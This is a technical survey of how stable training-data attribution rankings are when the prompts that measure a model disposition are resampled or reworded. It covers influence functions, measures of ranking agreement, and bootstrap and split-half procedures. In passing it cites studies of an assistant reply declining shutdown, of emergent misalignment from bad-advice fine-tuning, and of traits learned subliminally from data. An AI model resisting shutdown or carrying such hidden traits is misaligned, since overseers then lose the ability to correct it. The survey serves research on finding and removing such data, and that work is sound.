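# How stable training-data attributions of model dispositions are when the prompts are resampled or reworded

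## How a disposition measured over many prompts is traced to training documents

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each document in a model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. A document here means one unit of training data, whether a web page or a single fine-tuning example. The methods produce a score for every document, which can be used to rank them. A developer who finds that a language model gives harmful advice or refuses harmless requests can use such a method to look for the texts behind the problem, then remove or rewrite them.

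Some of this work traces one answer at a time to training documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, searched for the training sequences that most raised the probability of particular replies, including one in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. A disposition, such as a rate of refusal, shows only over many prompts, so one reply represents it poorly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that attribution from a single test example favours documents that merely share words with it, and that a trait such as flattery can be expressed in too many ways for one example to represent them all.

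Researchers measure the disposition over a set of prompts and attribute the result to training documents. Those prompts are a sample of the possible ones, and a second team measuring the same disposition would write or draw different prompts. If that team's ranking of the training documents also differed, a developer acting on it would remove different documents.

The term "disposition" assumes that something about a model persists from prompt to prompt. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares models' values, offers some support for this assumption. It tested five language models under each of five personas, set by an instruction placed before the prompt, and found that the choice of model explained 21% of the variance in scores and the persona 79%. This shows that the text given to a model can affect its scores more than the choice of model does, but the 79% does not estimate how much ordinary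 prompts matter, because a persona instruction is a much stronger intervention than a change of question.

### From a behaviour to a gradient

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied all the steps to emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples to become harmful in general. They fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education, then asked each model 44 questions and collected ten completions per question. Another language model scored each completion from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned).

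The next step is to form a measurement function, which *MAGIC* (2025) defines as a function that takes a trained model and returns a single number. Gradient-based attribution also requires that this number be differentiable in the model's parameters, and a judge's verdict on a finished text is not. The way round comes from reinforcement learning. Write $x_j$ for prompt $j$, $r(x_j,y)$ for the judge's score of completion $y$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x_j)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$. The expected score on the prompt, $f_j(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x_j,y)]$, is differentiable even though the individual scores are not. With $K$ sampled completions $y_{j1},\dots,y_{jK}$, scores $r_{jk}$ and mean score $\bar r_j$, an estimate of its gradient (up to a constant factor) is

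$$g_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{jk}-\bar r_j)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_{jk}\mid x_j).$$

Each completion shifts the parameters to make itself more likely if it scored above the prompt's mean and less likely if it scored below. Because a score of 9 means "aligned", attributing misalignment requires reversing the sign of the scores. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recommend this method for any behaviour that a judge can recognise but no ready-made loss function captures, in *Bergson*, which describes the software library that Paulo and colleagues used. In robotics, *CUPID* (2025) similarly relates a policy's performance to influence scores on the log-likelihoods of its actions.

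Subtracting the mean cancels whatever the completions have in common, such as being in English. It also makes every weight in the sum zero when all ten completions of a prompt receive the same score. Such a prompt drops out, so in a set of 44 prompts, fewer than 44 may affect the ranking. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used 25 scored outputs for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and kept only the prompts with a consistent outcome in at least 80% of the outputs. That filter suits a study that needs clear cases of refusal and compliance, but the gradient above gets most of its signal from prompts with mixed outcomes.

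Using a proxy instead of sampling and judging replies takes less compute. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) measures refusal as the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't". It reports that this phrase covers about 88% of refusals but misses subtler ones, so documents that affect the subtler refusals receive too little credit.

### The influence score

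The other ingredient is the gradient of each document's training loss. Suppose that training gives document $z_i$ a little extra weight. The parameters settle in a slightly different place, and the measurement function changes with them. The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, is the first-order estimate of that change:

$$I_f(z_i)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta).$$

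$\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $f$ for the measurement function, and $L(z_i,\theta)$ for the model's loss on document $z_i$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. $H^{-1}$ stretches that push along directions where the training loss is flat and shrinks it where the loss is steeply curved. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the effect on the behaviour. A positive score means that more weight on the document strengthens the behaviour. If $f$ is a loss, as in the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a positive score means that the document harms performance, so two rankings are comparable only once they use the same sign convention.

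The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, but large networks do not reach one. Away from a minimum, $H$ may have negative eigenvalues or no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore substitute $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix (an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative eigenvalues), $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse. Even this matrix is far too large to invert directly, so they approximate it layer by layer with EK-FAC. Other researchers simplify further. Paulo and colleagues also tried omitting the matrix and using the cosine similarity between the two gradients at the end of training. *LESS* (2024) adds up first-order effects over every training step that used the document.

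### Averaging over prompts

Let the measurement function be the average over $n$ prompts, $f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j f_j$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the influence function is linear in $\nabla_\theta f$. It follows that

$$I_f(z_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}S_{ij},\qquad S_{ij}=-\nabla_\theta f_j(\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta).$$

The numbers $S_{ij}$ form the score matrix, with one row per document and one column per prompt. A document's influence on the disposition is the average of its row, and the top-k list consists of the $k$ documents with the highest averages. If the model and the documents stay fixed, changing the prompts changes only the columns. A researcher who keeps the whole matrix can therefore rank the documents for any subset of the prompts without running the model again, which is impossible after averaging the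 gradients first and storing only the final scores. Keeping the matrix is feasible at scale because a document's gradient does not depend on the prompt, so it can be computed once for many prompts. Grosse and colleagues do this by holding hundreds of compressed query gradients in memory.

If software scales each prompt's gradient $g_j$ to length one before averaging, document $i$'s score against the averaged gradient no longer equals the plain average of its per-prompt scores $S_{ij}$. It becomes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j S_{ij}/\lVert g_j\rVert$, which gives more weight to prompts with small gradients. This can change the ranking of documents. Suppose two prompts have gradients of lengths 10 and 1, and document A scores 4 and −0.5 on them while document B scores 2 and 0.8. A ranks first on the plain averages, 1.75 to 1.4, but B ranks first after normalisation, 0.5 to −0.05. This change is easy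 to make without noticing, because a sample configuration that Quirke and colleagues print for TrackStar, one of the methods in their library, turns on both unit normalisation and averaging of the query gradients. Normalising once, after averaging, divides all scores by the same number and does not change the ranking.

Dividing by the length of the document's own gradient rescales a whole row, so the identity still holds, but the order of the documents can change a great deal. When Habibi and colleagues tried this, the normalised scores correlated at −0.80 with the raw ones and reversed the expected order of refusal and compliance examples, so they left the division out. The cosine similarity used by Paulo and colleagues includes the same division, and it did almost as well as EK-FAC in their retraining tests. Whether the division helps evidently depends on the set-up.

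Some measurement functions are fitted to all the prompts jointly instead of averaged over them. Habibi and colleagues describe each of several thousand prompts by 75 internal features of the model. They then predict the refusal log-probability from these features with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients. With the features in a matrix $X$, the log-probabilities in a vector $Y$ and a penalty $c$, the coefficients are $W=(X^{\top}X+cI)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$. A document's score is the inner product of $W$ with the change in $W$ that one training step on the document would cause. Every prompt enters the inverse matrix, so replacing one prompt changes the weight of all the others. A new prompt set therefore requires a new fit, because there is no fixed score matrix whose rows could be averaged.

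Kowal and colleagues use a concept direction, a vector $v$ in the space of the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Their measurement function is the activation along that vector, $v^{\top}a(x;\theta)$, on a test prompt $x$. For a fixed $v$, averaging this over prompts obeys the identity. They then derive faster scores by treating two of the matrices in the formula as identity matrices, which reduces it to $v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z_i)$, a score that depends only on the document and on $v$. The fastest variant, the document's own activation along $v$, took 57 seconds on 1,000 training examples, against 1,161 for the influence function. Changing the test prompts cannot change the rankings these scores produce, but when $v$ comes from a probe, changing the sample of examples used to fit the probe can, because another sample would give another $v$.

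### What else can move the ranking

Five things can change while the disposition under study is still called by the same name: the prompts, the sampled completions, the judge, the random seed of training, and the approximation used to compute the influence score.

Resampling the completions changes the estimate of each $g_j$, which adds noise within every column of the score matrix. Sampling more completions per prompt reduces this noise but not the variation due to the choice of prompts. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from their judge, Qwen 3 32B, correlated at about 0.9 with those from GPT-4.1-mini. This suggests that the scores are fairly robust to the choice between these judges, but it does not establish how closely the two resulting document rankings would agree.

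The seed fixes the initial values of any new parameters and the order of the data. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, influence scores from different seeds of the same model correlate at 0.75 to 0.85, so there is some disagreement even when the prompts stay the same. Adding prompts will not remove it. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), which averages its outcome over 31 queries and fits each seed separately, states that queries answered by one model share one training run and so cannot replace independent runs.

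The method used to approximate influence may matter most. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times, and checked how well the summed influence scores predicted the order of the actual outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the method of *MAGIC*, which differentiates through the entire training run. It was 0.39 for SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. These figures come from one small model and single test items, and averaging over prompts could raise them. Even so, a ranking of training documents that stayed the same across prompt sets could still predict the effects of retraining poorly.

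Shortcuts in the search can also produce differences that look like effects of the prompts. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only the 10,000 sequences whose words overlapped most with the query's. They warn that when two queries then return different documents, the filter may be the cause rather than a difference in influence.

### Two questions about the prompts

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) include one of these sources of variation, the random seed used in training, in their definition of influence. Training with a random seed amounts to drawing one model from a distribution of possible models, so they define a document's influence as the difference between the distributions of the measurement with and without that document. They can compare the means, the variances, or the whole distributions (using the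 Wasserstein distance). In a small regression example, the training point that most shifted the mean was not the one that most changed the distribution.

One can treat the prompt set as a random draw in the same way, holding the trained model fixed. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), on choosing data for reinforcement learning, defines influence with respect to a test distribution $q$ of prompts but computes it on a small validation set. *GradAlign* (2026) also estimates its target gradient from a small validation set. The quantity of interest is a document's average score over all of $q$, which the row average over $n$ prompts estimates.

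If new prompts are of the same kind as the old ones, both sets come from the same distribution $q$, so any disagreement between their document rankings is sampling error, and more prompts reduce it. If the new prompts are of another kind, perhaps with a new wording, a new author or a new type of situation, $q$ itself has changed. A document's true average may then differ between the two distributions, and adding prompts will not remove that difference. For example, the questions that Paulo and colleagues used to measure misalignment include one about scuba diving without training, one about a pan of burning oil, and "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" The first two could pass for draws from the same pool of safety questions, but the third belongs to a different pool.

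Few researchers have directly tested whether attributions remain stable when the prompts are resampled or reworded. Habibi et al. and Paulo et al. both recomputed attributions on changed prompt sets. Switching to another kind of prompt also changes the sample, so any such comparison mixes the two effects. Disagreement between rankings from two prompt sources is therefore evidence that the kind of prompt matters only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between rankings from two sets of the same size drawn from one source.

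## Measures of agreement between two rankings of documents

Testing whether two prompt sources disagree more than two samples from one source requires a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Suppose that two prompt sets each give every one of $N$ training documents an influence score, $a_i$ from one set and $b_i$ from the other. Several standard measures reduce these scores to one number for agreement, and on the same pair of rankings one measure can be near its maximum while another is zero. The choice of measure should depend on how the ranking will be used. A developer who deletes the 100 highest-scoring documents needs that list to stay the same, whereas one who weights every document in training according to its score needs the whole ranking to stay the same.

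### Top-k lists and chance

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two top-k lists and $r=|A\cap B|$ the number of documents they share. Overlap at k is $r/k$. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), which ranks prompts rather than documents, uses this ratio to check decision-level stability and rank correlations to check global stability. Overlap does not reflect the order within the lists or anything below rank $k$, so a document that slips from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ counts the same as one that falls to the bottom.

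The Jaccard index divides the shared documents by all the documents that appear in either list:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{r}{2k-r}.$$

For two lists of equal length, the Jaccard index gives the same information as overlap but has a lower value. Two lists of 100 documents that share 50 have an overlap of 0.50 and a Jaccard index of 0.33, so a reader comparing figures from two papers has to check which measure each paper used. The Jaccard index is more useful when the lists differ in length, for example when each contains all documents with a positive score.

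Two lists will share some documents by chance. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva calculates the expected number for lists of input variables, and the same calculation holds for documents. If $A$ is fixed and $B$ is drawn at random, each of the $k$ documents in $A$ has a probability of $k/N$ of being in $B$, so the expected number of shared documents is $k^2/N$ and the expected overlap is $k/N$. With the 5,900 fine-tuning examples used by Paulo and colleagues, two random lists of 100 would share 1.7 documents on average, and five or more only about 3% of the time. Two random lists of 1,770, or 30% of the data, would share 531 on average. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore strong evidence of agreement between lists of 100, but it is no evidence of agreement when the lists have 1,770 documents.

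Kuncheva's index removes this dependence by rescaling the shared count so that chance gives 0 and identical lists give 1:

$$I_C=\frac{r-k^2/N}{k-k^2/N}=\frac{rN-k^2}{k(N-k)}.$$

In her example, two lists of three items drawn from ten share two items, which gives an overlap of 0.67, a Jaccard index of 0.50 and a corrected index of 0.52. If the three items came from 5,900, the corrected index would be 0.67, the same as the plain overlap to two decimals, so the correction matters only when $k$ is a sizeable share of $N$. She also generated random rankings and found that the average Jaccard index rose as the lists grew longer, while the corrected index stayed near zero.

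The correction assumes that every document is equally likely to rank highly by chance. Attribution methods often violate this assumption, so chance cannot be the only baseline for comparison.

### Whole rankings

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between document $i$'s ranks in the two rankings. Without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of documents instead. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

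$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

A randomly chosen pair of documents has the same order in both rankings with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. Both correlations are 0 on average for random rankings and 1 for identical ones, and neither depends on how far apart the scores are.

Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. A move from rank 1 to rank 11 counts as much as a move from rank 3,001 to rank 3,011. This is a drawback for attribution because many documents may have almost no influence on a given disposition. Their scores are all near zero, so small estimation errors decide their order. A low Spearman correlation can then come mostly from documents that no developer would consider removing.

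With more than two rankings, the usual summary is the average over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, prove that for Spearman's correlation this average equals

$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^2}{(N^2-1)/12},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the sample variance of document $i$'s rank across the rankings. Take their illustration, in which three rankings give five items the ranks (5, 3, 1, 4, 2), (4, 3, 1, 5, 2) and (5, 3, 2, 4, 1). One item never moves and the other four have a variance of one third, so the average variance is 0.267. The denominator is 2, and the result is 0.87. The pairwise correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, with the same average. The variance form is quicker to compute when there are many rankings, and the separate $s_i^2$ also identify the documents that move most.

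Pearson's correlation works on the scores themselves:

$$\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Swapping two nearly equal scores has almost no effect on Pearson's correlation, which is often desirable, but a few documents with extreme scores can determine the result on their own. Adding a constant to all the scores in one ranking changes neither Pearson's correlation nor the rank correlations. This matters for influence scores because zero separates documents that strengthen the behaviour from those that weaken it. Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if a developer who removes every document with a positive score would remove 500 documents under one and 2,000 under the other.

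Top-k lists are a special case of this formula. If each document gets a 1 when it is in the list and a 0 when it is not, Pearson's correlation between the two sets of labels equals Kuncheva's index, as Nogueira and colleagues point out.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, address ranked lists that are incomplete or have only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, averages the overlap at every depth and gives the greatest weight to the shallowest. With $A_d$ for the overlap between the first $d$ documents of each ranking,

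$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fall with depth. The first $D$ depths receive $1-p^D$ of the total weight. At $p=0.9$ the first ten depths receive 65%, and at $p=0.98$ a list of 100 documents covers 87%. Rank-biased overlap does not depend on the sizes of the scores, and documents far below the most heavily weighted depths have little effect on it.

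Two random rankings of $N$ documents have an expected rank-biased overlap of about $1/(N(1-p))$, because on average they share a fraction $d/N$ of their top $d$ documents. This baseline is 0.10 for 100 documents at $p=0.9$, but less than 0.01 for 5,900 documents at $p=0.98$.

Researchers often keep only the top of a ranking, which leaves part of the rank-biased overlap sum unknown. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that Webber and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds for this case and a point estimate that most users report. Their own paper deals with tied scores. Breaking ties by document number inflates the agreement because it puts the tied documents in the same order in both rankings. Ties can occur in attribution too, since exact duplicates in the training data have the same gradient and hence the same influence score, and documents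 that a keyword filter has skipped have no score. Corsi and Urbano give one correction for comparisons against a reference ranking and another for comparisons without one. The second is the right one for comparing two prompt sets when neither is the reference.

### An example with 100 documents

Let 100 documents have ranks 1 to 100 under one prompt set. In a first comparison, the documents at ranks 1 to 3 trade places with those at ranks 4 to 6 under the other prompt set, and the rest stay put. Six documents have each moved by three ranks, so $\sum d_i^2=6\times 9=54$ and

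$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 54}{100\times 9{,}999}=0.9997.$$

The two top-3 lists nevertheless have no document in common. In the reverse case, the top three documents keep their places and the other 97 are in random order. The top-3 overlap is then 1, but Spearman's correlation averages only 0.09.

| Measure | Ranks 1–3 trade with 4–6 | Top three stay, rest shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at 3 | 0 | 1 |
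| Jaccard index at 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance-corrected overlap at 3 | −0.03 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.9997 | 0.09 |
| Kendall | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Pearson, evenly spaced scores | 0.9997 | 0.09 |
| Pearson, three scores of 10 and the rest near 0 | −0.03 | about 1 |

Rank-biased overlap can rate either change as the milder one, depending on $p$. At $p = 0.9$, the first three depths carry 27% of the weight and the trade looks milder. At $p = 0.5$, they carry 88% and the trade looks far worse. Pearson's correlation similarly depends on the spacing of the scores. Losing the top three documents lowers it a lot if they score far above the rest, but only a little if the scores are evenly spaced.

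The length of the list matters just as much. If a developer removes three documents, the trade changes the whole list and the shuffle changes nothing. If the developer removes six, the trade makes no difference, but the shuffle replaces about half the list. Reporting overlap for several values of $k$ would show this dependence on length, which a single value can miss. In a larger collection, the global correlations are even less sensitive to changes near the top. If the top 100 of 5,900 documents trade places with the next 100, Spearman's correlation is still 0.9999.

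### Agreement in outcome

Conversely, a low correlation may hide agreement that is good enough in practice. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) make this argument in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, which compares 12 attribution methods across 7 base models and 5 tasks. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Rank correlations between methods of different types were low, but they contend that global correlation is too strict a test for uses such as data selection, where knowing which of two documents matters more can be enough.

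They therefore drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each test item. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs to predict which document one method ranks higher, using the difference between the two documents' scores under another method. They then measured its accuracy on the remaining pairs. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods were of the same type. Some of these pairs of methods, notably plain gradient similarity and a method that uses the Hessian, had high accuracy but negligible rank correlation.

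The regression has a single input and no intercept, so in effect it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy on a test item should be close to $(1+|\tau|)/2$, and an accuracy of 0.75 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. These correlations can average out to nearly zero over many items only if their sign varies from item to item. A developer who used one method in place of the other would then sometimes delete the documents that weaken the behaviour. The result does support looking at correlations item by item before averaging them. The study compares methods on the same test items, not one method on different prompt sets, and it does not test whether agreement on pairs predicts success in use.

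Retraining tests agreement more directly. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the measured disposition when the model is retrained without the documents in $S$. Two lists $A$ and $B$ agree in outcome if $\Delta(A)$ and $\Delta(B)$ are similar and both clearly exceed the effect of removing a random set of the same size.

Two attribution methods can rank different training examples highest and still score about the same on a removal test. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 6,920 labelled film-review sentences and picked 50 test sentences at random. For each one, they removed the 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the classifier, and recorded the change in the probability of the original prediction. The average drop was 0.526 for influence functions and 0.540 for a method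 that ranks examples by how close they are to the test sentence in the model's internal representation, although the two methods retrieved different examples and their rankings correlated only modestly. Random removal produced a drop of 0.021. When they removed 50 examples instead of 500, the drops were 0.054 for influence functions, 0.028 for the similarity method and 0.028 for random removal, so there was little effect to compare at that length.

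Kowal and colleagues report a similar pattern for harmful traits. The influence scores from their four methods fell into two groups, one based on concept vectors and one on gradients, with higher correlations within each group than between them. Filtering out the highest-scoring examples still reduced the trait substantially in every setting. However, the methods performed differently on a set of school mathematics problems, where simple vector filtering sometimes failed to find the harmful examples.

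Two lists that share few documents can still have the same effect in training, probably because many documents teach the same thing and different subsets may each contain enough of them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studied models that pick up a trait, such as a fondness for an animal, from training data that does not visibly mention it. For one trait, the 30% of samples with the highest attribution were enough to reproduce the effect of the full set, but the top 10% fell well short. For another trait, a preference for elephants, filtering worked less well. The study did not compare two lists, but it suggests that agreement in outcome has to be checked for the trait and list length being used.

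The test is fairer if the prompts used to measure $\Delta$ belong to neither set, since each list has an advantage on the prompts used to select it. Retraining should also be repeated, because small differences can arise by chance. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, removed 5% of the synthetic tasks used to train a model for tabular data. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation of classes) fell by 0.013 when they removed the highest-ranked tasks, and by an average of 0.002 over four random removals, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Given that variation, a gap of 0.002 between two lists would mean little.

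Even a well-run test of this kind is not enough for every use. Someone who reads the top documents to find out why a model flatters its users needs those documents to be the same in both rankings, or at least of the same sort. Kuncheva warns that showing a user only one subset may mislead when many different subsets are about equally good.

### Agreement between groups of documents

A ranking that is unstable for single documents may be stable when the documents are grouped by website, topic, author or component dataset of a fine-tuning mixture. If two near-identical posts from the same forum swap places, the overlap between top-k lists can fall, but the forum's average score stays the same.

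Bouadi and colleagues compared the stability of rankings of single tasks with that of rankings of mechanisms, using 5,000 synthetic training tasks. Their generator recorded which mechanisms, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut, had shaped each task. A mechanism's score is, up to a constant, the average normalised score of the tasks it shaped. They varied the training seed and the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and averaged Spearman's correlation over pairs of rankings. For influence functions, the average correlation was 0.85 between rankings of single tasks and 0.91 between rankings of mechanisms, although the paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86. Grouping tasks by mechanism also raised the correlation for the other three attribution methods, by 0.02 to 0.06.

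Grouping may help less when the prompts change. Averaging removes errors that are independent across documents, but a change of prompts alters $\nabla_\theta f$, which enters every document's score, so documents with similar gradients rise or fall together. Averaging over a group of such documents therefore cancels little of the change. Bouadi and colleagues report figures only for seeds and checkpoints, so whether grouping helps across prompt sets has to be measured separately.

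A correlation over ten groups of documents is much noisier than one over thousands of individual documents, and it also depends on how the groups are defined. Analysts should fix the grouping before comparing the rankings, because otherwise they could search for one that makes the rankings agree.

### Three reference points

An overlap of 0.4 between the lists from two prompt sets can be interpreted only against a baseline. The lowest baseline is the agreement expected by chance, which is $k/N$ for overlap, zero for the corrected index and the correlations, and roughly $1/(N(1-p))$ for rank-biased overlap. Agreement above chance shows that some factor affects both rankings, but that factor may not be the disposition.

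Comparing a ranking with one for an unrelated disposition helps show whether it is specific to the disposition being studied. If the prompts measure harmful advice, one can use the same model and method to rank the same documents by their influence on the use of bullet points. Documents that come top in both rankings are probably there for reasons unconnected with harmful advice.

The study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues contains an old but clear case of this problem. They used each training example as the test item, so a method should have ranked that same example as the most influential. On the film-review sentences, the cosine similarity of gradients did so 95.9% of the time, while influence functions and the plain dot product of gradients did so 0.01% of the time. A method that returned one fixed example for every target would be right once in 6,920 attempts, or 0.014%. They attribute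 the failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which some methods rank at the top for any target. (Their text lists the cosine version among the failures, but their tables show that the plain dot product failed.) The lists from such a method would barely change under new prompts, so they would score highly on every measure in this section but provide no information about the behaviour in question.

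Not all methods behave this way. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compared the top-k lists for different images from the same image generator. The average overlap was usually between 2% and 7%, where random lists would share 2%. If lists for different dispositions overlapped this little, an overlap of 0.4 between two prompt sets for the same disposition would be strong evidence that the lists are specific to it. The evidence would be weak if the lists for harmful advice and for bullet points already overlapped by 0.35.

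The remaining reference point is the agreement between the original ranking and one produced with the same prompts after retraining the model with a new seed. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applies this standard to two other scores for training examples, the size of the prediction error early in training and the fluctuation of the predicted probability over time. It estimates what share of the differences between examples would reappear after retraining. For some classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of labelled images, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative, so the order of those examples depended mostly on the seed. Influence scores can be much more stable, as the seed-to-seed correlations in the bad-advice study of Paulo and colleagues show.

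Agreement between prompt sets should be compared with agreement between training seeds, because a developer who removes documents will have to retrain the model, which can also change the ranking. If rankings from two prompt sets agree at 0.95 on one model, while rankings from two seeds agree at 0.80 on one prompt set, averaging over several trained models will improve the ranking more than better prompts will. If the rankings from the two prompt sets agree at only 0.50, the choice of prompts is the larger problem.

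## Resampling one prompt set with the bootstrap and split halves

Measuring how much document rankings differ between two prompt sets from the same source requires two sets, and most researchers have only one. With the bootstrap or the split-half method, they can build new prompt sets from the columns of the score matrix and rank the documents again, without changing the model or the training data.

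The bootstrap imitates a new prompt set of the same size:

1. Draw $n$ columns at random from the $n$ available, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each document's scores over the drawn columns.
3. Rank the documents by these averages and record the top-k list.
4. Compare the new ranking with the original one.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times, and report the average agreement and its spread.

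Each bootstrap sample must use the same prompts for every document, because a real second prompt set would also be the same for all documents. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks eight language models this way, using the same resampled prompts for every model, and reports the share of bootstrap samples in which each model keeps its rank.

The split-half method makes two smaller sets with no prompt in common:

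1. Shuffle the columns and divide them into two halves.
2. Average each document's scores within each half, and rank the documents twice.
3. Compare the two rankings.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and report the average and the spread.

Agreement between halves can vary widely from one random split to another. In *Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026), which studies how useful pieces of evidence are to different readers, 1,000 splits of one dataset gave a median agreement of 0.60, and the middle 95% ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) averages over 20 random splits for this reason. The range over splits is not a confidence interval for a new prompt set, since every split reuses the same prompts. Each half also contains only half the prompts, which lowers the agreement. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026)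 corrects for this with the Spearman-Brown formula.

### Agreement that comes from shared prompts

Results from the two procedures are not on the same scale. Suppose that all documents have the same true influence, so that the original ranking is pure noise, and that the errors of different documents are independent. Two disjoint halves then correlate at 0 on average. A bootstrap average, however, equals the original average plus fresh noise of about the same size. Half of its variance comes from the original, so the two correlate at about $1/\sqrt{2}=0.71$. A correlation of 0.75 between two halves would be good evidence of a stable ranking, but between a bootstrap sample and the original it would mean almost nothing. (The floor is lower if documents share their errors, or if the ranking uses absolute values.)

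Two overlapping prompt sets can give similar scores simply because they share prompts. Habibi and colleagues scored their 200 fine-tuning examples for influence on refusal using 5,326 harmful prompts, and again using 3,986 prompts with equal numbers of refusals and compliances. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.862, and the top-50 lists shared 40 examples. Habibi and colleagues describe the scores as highly stable, but the correlation is weak evidence about what an independent prompt set would give. They made the balanced set by dropping prompts that the model refused, and the sizes suggest that it lies almost entirely inside the larger one. If the scores were plain averages, those from a full prompt set and from a random three-quarters of it would correlate at $\sqrt{3986/5326}=0.87$ even if they were all noise. This calculation applies only loosely because the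 actual scores come from a joint fit.

In the same study, Habibi and colleagues also drew three random sets of 2,000 harmful prompts. For each set, they compared the average influence of the examples that teach refusal of harmful requests with that of the examples that teach compliance with harmless ones. The gap ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the draw, although any two sets would have shared over a third of their prompts. They call these small draws indicative rather than conclusive and recommend larger evaluation sets.

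### What to store and what to recompute

With 25,000 documents and 100 prompts, the score matrix holds 2.5 million numbers and takes up 10 MB at four bytes each. An ordinary laptop can process a thousand bootstrap samples in seconds, because they require one multiplication of this matrix by a table of draw counts and then a thousand sorts.

Many attribution runs merge the prompts before scoring, so they never produce the matrix. Kowal and colleagues, for instance, describe attributing the summed loss over a whole test set. Scoring the documents against the gradient of that sum yields a single column. To resample the prompts, the researcher must compute a separate gradient for each one and take its inner product with every document's gradient. The amount of computation depends mainly on whether the document gradients were stored. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected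 One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method that compresses and stores them, so new queries need no further backward passes over the training data. Without stored gradients, the researcher has to process the entire training set a second time.

For a very large corpus, a compromise is to divide the prompts at random into 20 blocks, average the gradients within each block, and store one column per block. The bootstrap and split halves then work on blocks instead of prompts. Blocks also suit MAGIC, because it needs a separate backward trace through the whole training run for each measurement. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used MAGIC to measure how Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates affect a language model, and ran it separately for each of two query sets. A column for each of their 80 animal-welfare queries would have required 80 backward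 traces per training run.

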